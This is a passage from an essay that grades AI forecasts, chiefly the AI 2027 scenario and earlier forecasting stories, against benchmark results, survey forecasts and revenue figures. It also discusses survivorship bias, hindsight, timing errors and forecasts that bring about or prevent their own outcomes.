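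Other readers also took METR's findings seriously. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was surprised mainly that others were surprised. He notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by the old rate of progress; the stronger case for acceleration depends on unreleased models.

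### Grades from outside the team

*AI 2027* has been graded by its own writers, so an outside check of the same months is useful. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared the predictions for August 2025 with results up to early October and found them late by "weeks, not months". Its grading was more generous than the writers' own. For Claude Opus 4.1 in August, it used a SWE-bench Verified score of 80%, while they used 74.5%. The higher score comes from letting the model make several attempts in parallel and choosing the best.

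The second prediction it checked was a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of simple tasks on a computer. One system scored 62% in late September and another 70% on 3 October. But both scores came from a corrected version of the test, which had raised one older model's result from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%. One commenter estimated that the best score on the original version was still about 56%.

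Readers also disagreed about what a delay of "weeks" meant. The delay was only a month, but progress predicted to take four months had taken five, which is 0.8 times the predicted pace. Stretching the whole story by the same factor would move the events of January 2027 to June. Other commenters used different starting scores and calculated that progress was between 33% and 60% slower than predicted. All of these calculations used two benchmarks over half a year, which is far too little data to tell whether the later chapters will happen.

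### What other forecasters expected

A grade for *AI 2027* is more informative alongside other people's forecasts for the same period. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It worked with AI Digest, which organised the survey, and the AI Futures Project, so this comparison is not fully independent either.

| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
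|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

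The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well, but they overestimated public concern and predicted barely half the actual revenue. An outdated figure in the survey explains a small part of the revenue error. The survey listed revenue of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Some forecasters tripled the survey's figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

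They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these median forecasts is 0.26, about the score from always answering 50%, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

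The survey attracted people who expected rapid progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but their forecasts for the year were about as accurate as everyone else's. A forecaster can be right about next year's benchmarks and wrong about what follows, so *AI 2027*'s good results for 2025 are weak support for its account of 2027.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at a longer period, the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were among the bolder ones, but he still expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.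 It had reached 94% by September 2026.

The forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He writes that an AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.86, which is close to the worst possible.

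Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but he takes the overall pace of 70–90% from its authors, so his praise is not an independent assessment. He did compare one prediction with the outcome himself. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

These reviews agree more than their titles suggest. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress on several technical measures, most other forecasts underestimated the pace, and nearly everybody underestimated how much customers would pay.

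### Two earlier stories

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" can be checked against more years of events than *AI 2027*. He wrote it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and correctly expected $100 million training runs and American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Several of his dates were too late. The chip restrictions came in October 2022, about two years earlier than in the story, and an AI played the board game Diplomacy at a high human level in 2022, while he had expected this in 2025. He also expected AI-written propaganda to do more damage than it has, as he later acknowledged.

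This record is good, but it mostly covers the ordinary growth of a technology that was already improving. Kokotajlo has called *AI 2027* the more speculative of the two, since it follows familiar trends for about two years and then has AI take over its own development. He thinks it would be a huge achievement if it looked as accurate in 2029 as the older story does now.

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, came out in June 2024. It forecast that AGI would arrive by 2027, that companies would build trillion-dollar computing clusters, and that the United States and China would race each other. A scorecard two years later divided it into eight claims, of which three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. Counting the on-track claims as successes gives a success rate of 75% for the four claims with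 a verdict, or 38% for all eight.

The wrong claim was that freely downloadable models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. The scorecard estimates that Chinese developers instead released such models only three to six months behind the best private ones. Readers of *How did Leo do?*, an earlier evaluation of the essay, had disagreed about this verdict more than any other. The private companies did stay ahead, so the claim is correct if it means only that. The scorecard judges the claim by what a careful reader would have understood in 2024, and it states in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would change the verdict. Both are good practices that other graders could copy.

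### Survivors, hindsight and easy predictions

People grade the scenarios they remember, which makes scenario writers as a group look more accurate than they are. Other people wrote stories for the workshops that produced "What 2026 Looks Like", but hardly anybody goes back to check theirs. Suppose 50 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. Each person has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right, but there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 50 will. If only that person's predictions become famous, the person will seem to be a skilled forecaster.

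Luck of this kind is unlikely to fully explain the accuracy of "What 2026 Looks Like", because its predictions were more specific than coin tosses. A fair comparison would still need to include every story from the workshops, and the grader should not know which authors had become well known.

Hindsight also affects how people interpret a prediction. The claim that AI agents would begin to transform some professions in 2025 could have meant many things when it was written. A grader in 2026 knows that coding agents succeeded and naturally reads the claim as a description of them. A simple check is to have two people write down, before the date arrives, what would make each prediction true, and to drop the predictions on which they disagree.

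A grader needs rival forecasts from the time to judge whether a prediction was easy, and the 2025 survey has a few. Its forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of the year. Both were too high. *AI 2027* did better on OSWorld, predicting 65% by August, while the survey's forecasters expected 60% by December. The actual score in December was 72.6%. However, most of the survey's answers were several months older, which gave the scenario an advantage. There are no comparable forecasts for the scenario's predictions about spies, treaties and the White House.

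### The right story at the wrong speed

Shell's planners expected the oil crisis but got its date wrong by about two years, and *AI 2027* may turn out to have a similar timing error. A long scenario built from the most likely event at each step tends to predict events too early. A step can finish only a little ahead of time but can be delayed for years, so its average duration is often longer than its most likely one.

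Suppose each of five steps has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. A writer who always picks the more likely duration ends up with a scenario that lasts 15 months. The average is 5 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9), or 27 months, and the chance that all five steps take three months is under 8%. A reader can partly correct for this by asking the writers how long each step would take if it went badly.

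Errors about the speed of events matter more to some readers than to others. A government that needs three years to build secure data centres could act on a scenario that predicts events a year too early and still benefit from the extra time, but an investor who bets on the dates could lose everything. In some scenarios, timing also affects which events happen. If Chinese models catch up with American ones before AI research is automated, the theft that drives the plot of *AI 2027* might never be worth the risk, and later dates would not make the scenario accurate.

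The multiplier assumes that everything in the scenario slows down by the same factor. But revenue is already ahead of the scenario, while the Chinese government's takeover has not begun. The more the pace varies between parts of the scenario, the less useful a single multiplier is.

### When a forecast becomes a plan

A forecast can help bring about the outcome it predicts, but graders usually ignore this effect. Moore's law is an example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers wrote shared roadmaps based on roughly this pace. Each company invested enough to keep up because it expected rivals to overtake it if it fell behind. The forecast deserves credit for its accuracy, but it was accurate partly because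 the industry worked to meet it.

*AI 2027* also has readers who could affect whether it comes true. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Such a reader might conclude that America should negotiate with China before 2027, or that it should race harder because China will steal whatever it can. The first reaction would make the scenario less likely to come true, and the second would make it more likely. *AI 2027* says that it aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation, but its writers cannot control which lesson a government draws.

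AI companies have also begun to act on disaster scenarios, and in October 2026 they rehearsed how they would respond after a catastrophe caused by AI. Rehearsals can expose practical gaps, such as not knowing whom to call, which a company can fix regardless of how likely a catastrophe is.

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar known for criticising "cyber-doom" stories about attacks that paralyse whole countries, objects that people treat such scenarios as evidence. A company invents a disaster to practise for, officials hear that the industry is preparing for one, and they take this as a reason to expect a real one. Lawson is right that a rehearsal's script is no evidence that the event will happen. The decision to hold a rehearsal is slightly more informative, since companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders do not. But they might equally hold one for reassurance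 or publicity, so test results from those models would be better evidence of the risk.

### When a warning works

A warning can also look like a failed forecast because people acted on it. Suppose a scenario's writers correctly give a disaster a 40% chance if nobody acts. Governments read the scenario and take steps that lower the chance to 10%, and the disaster does not happen. The writers' original 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. A sceptic who said 5% gets a better score, 0.0025, despite having badly underestimated the danger before governments acted.

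Anyone whose prediction simply failed can make the same argument, so it needs evidence. A grader can check whether the early steps of the scenario happened, whether somebody made a serious effort to respond to the warning, and whether places that ignored it did worse, though this last comparison won't be possible for a worldwide disaster. The year 2000 computer problem gave mixed evidence. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, and few important systems failed on 1 January 2000. But countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least some of the work was unnecessary.

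Writers can reduce the confusion by stating how they assume other people will react. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have made their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. They had previously left this unclear, and some of them had been making different assumptions. Under the new condition, a pause won by campaigners would not count against their dates, but nobody could score those dates either. A smaller slowdown would be harder to handle, because the writers could blame almost any missed date on a new law or a delayed model release. They could prevent this by stating now how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast, such as a halt of at least six months in the largest training runs.
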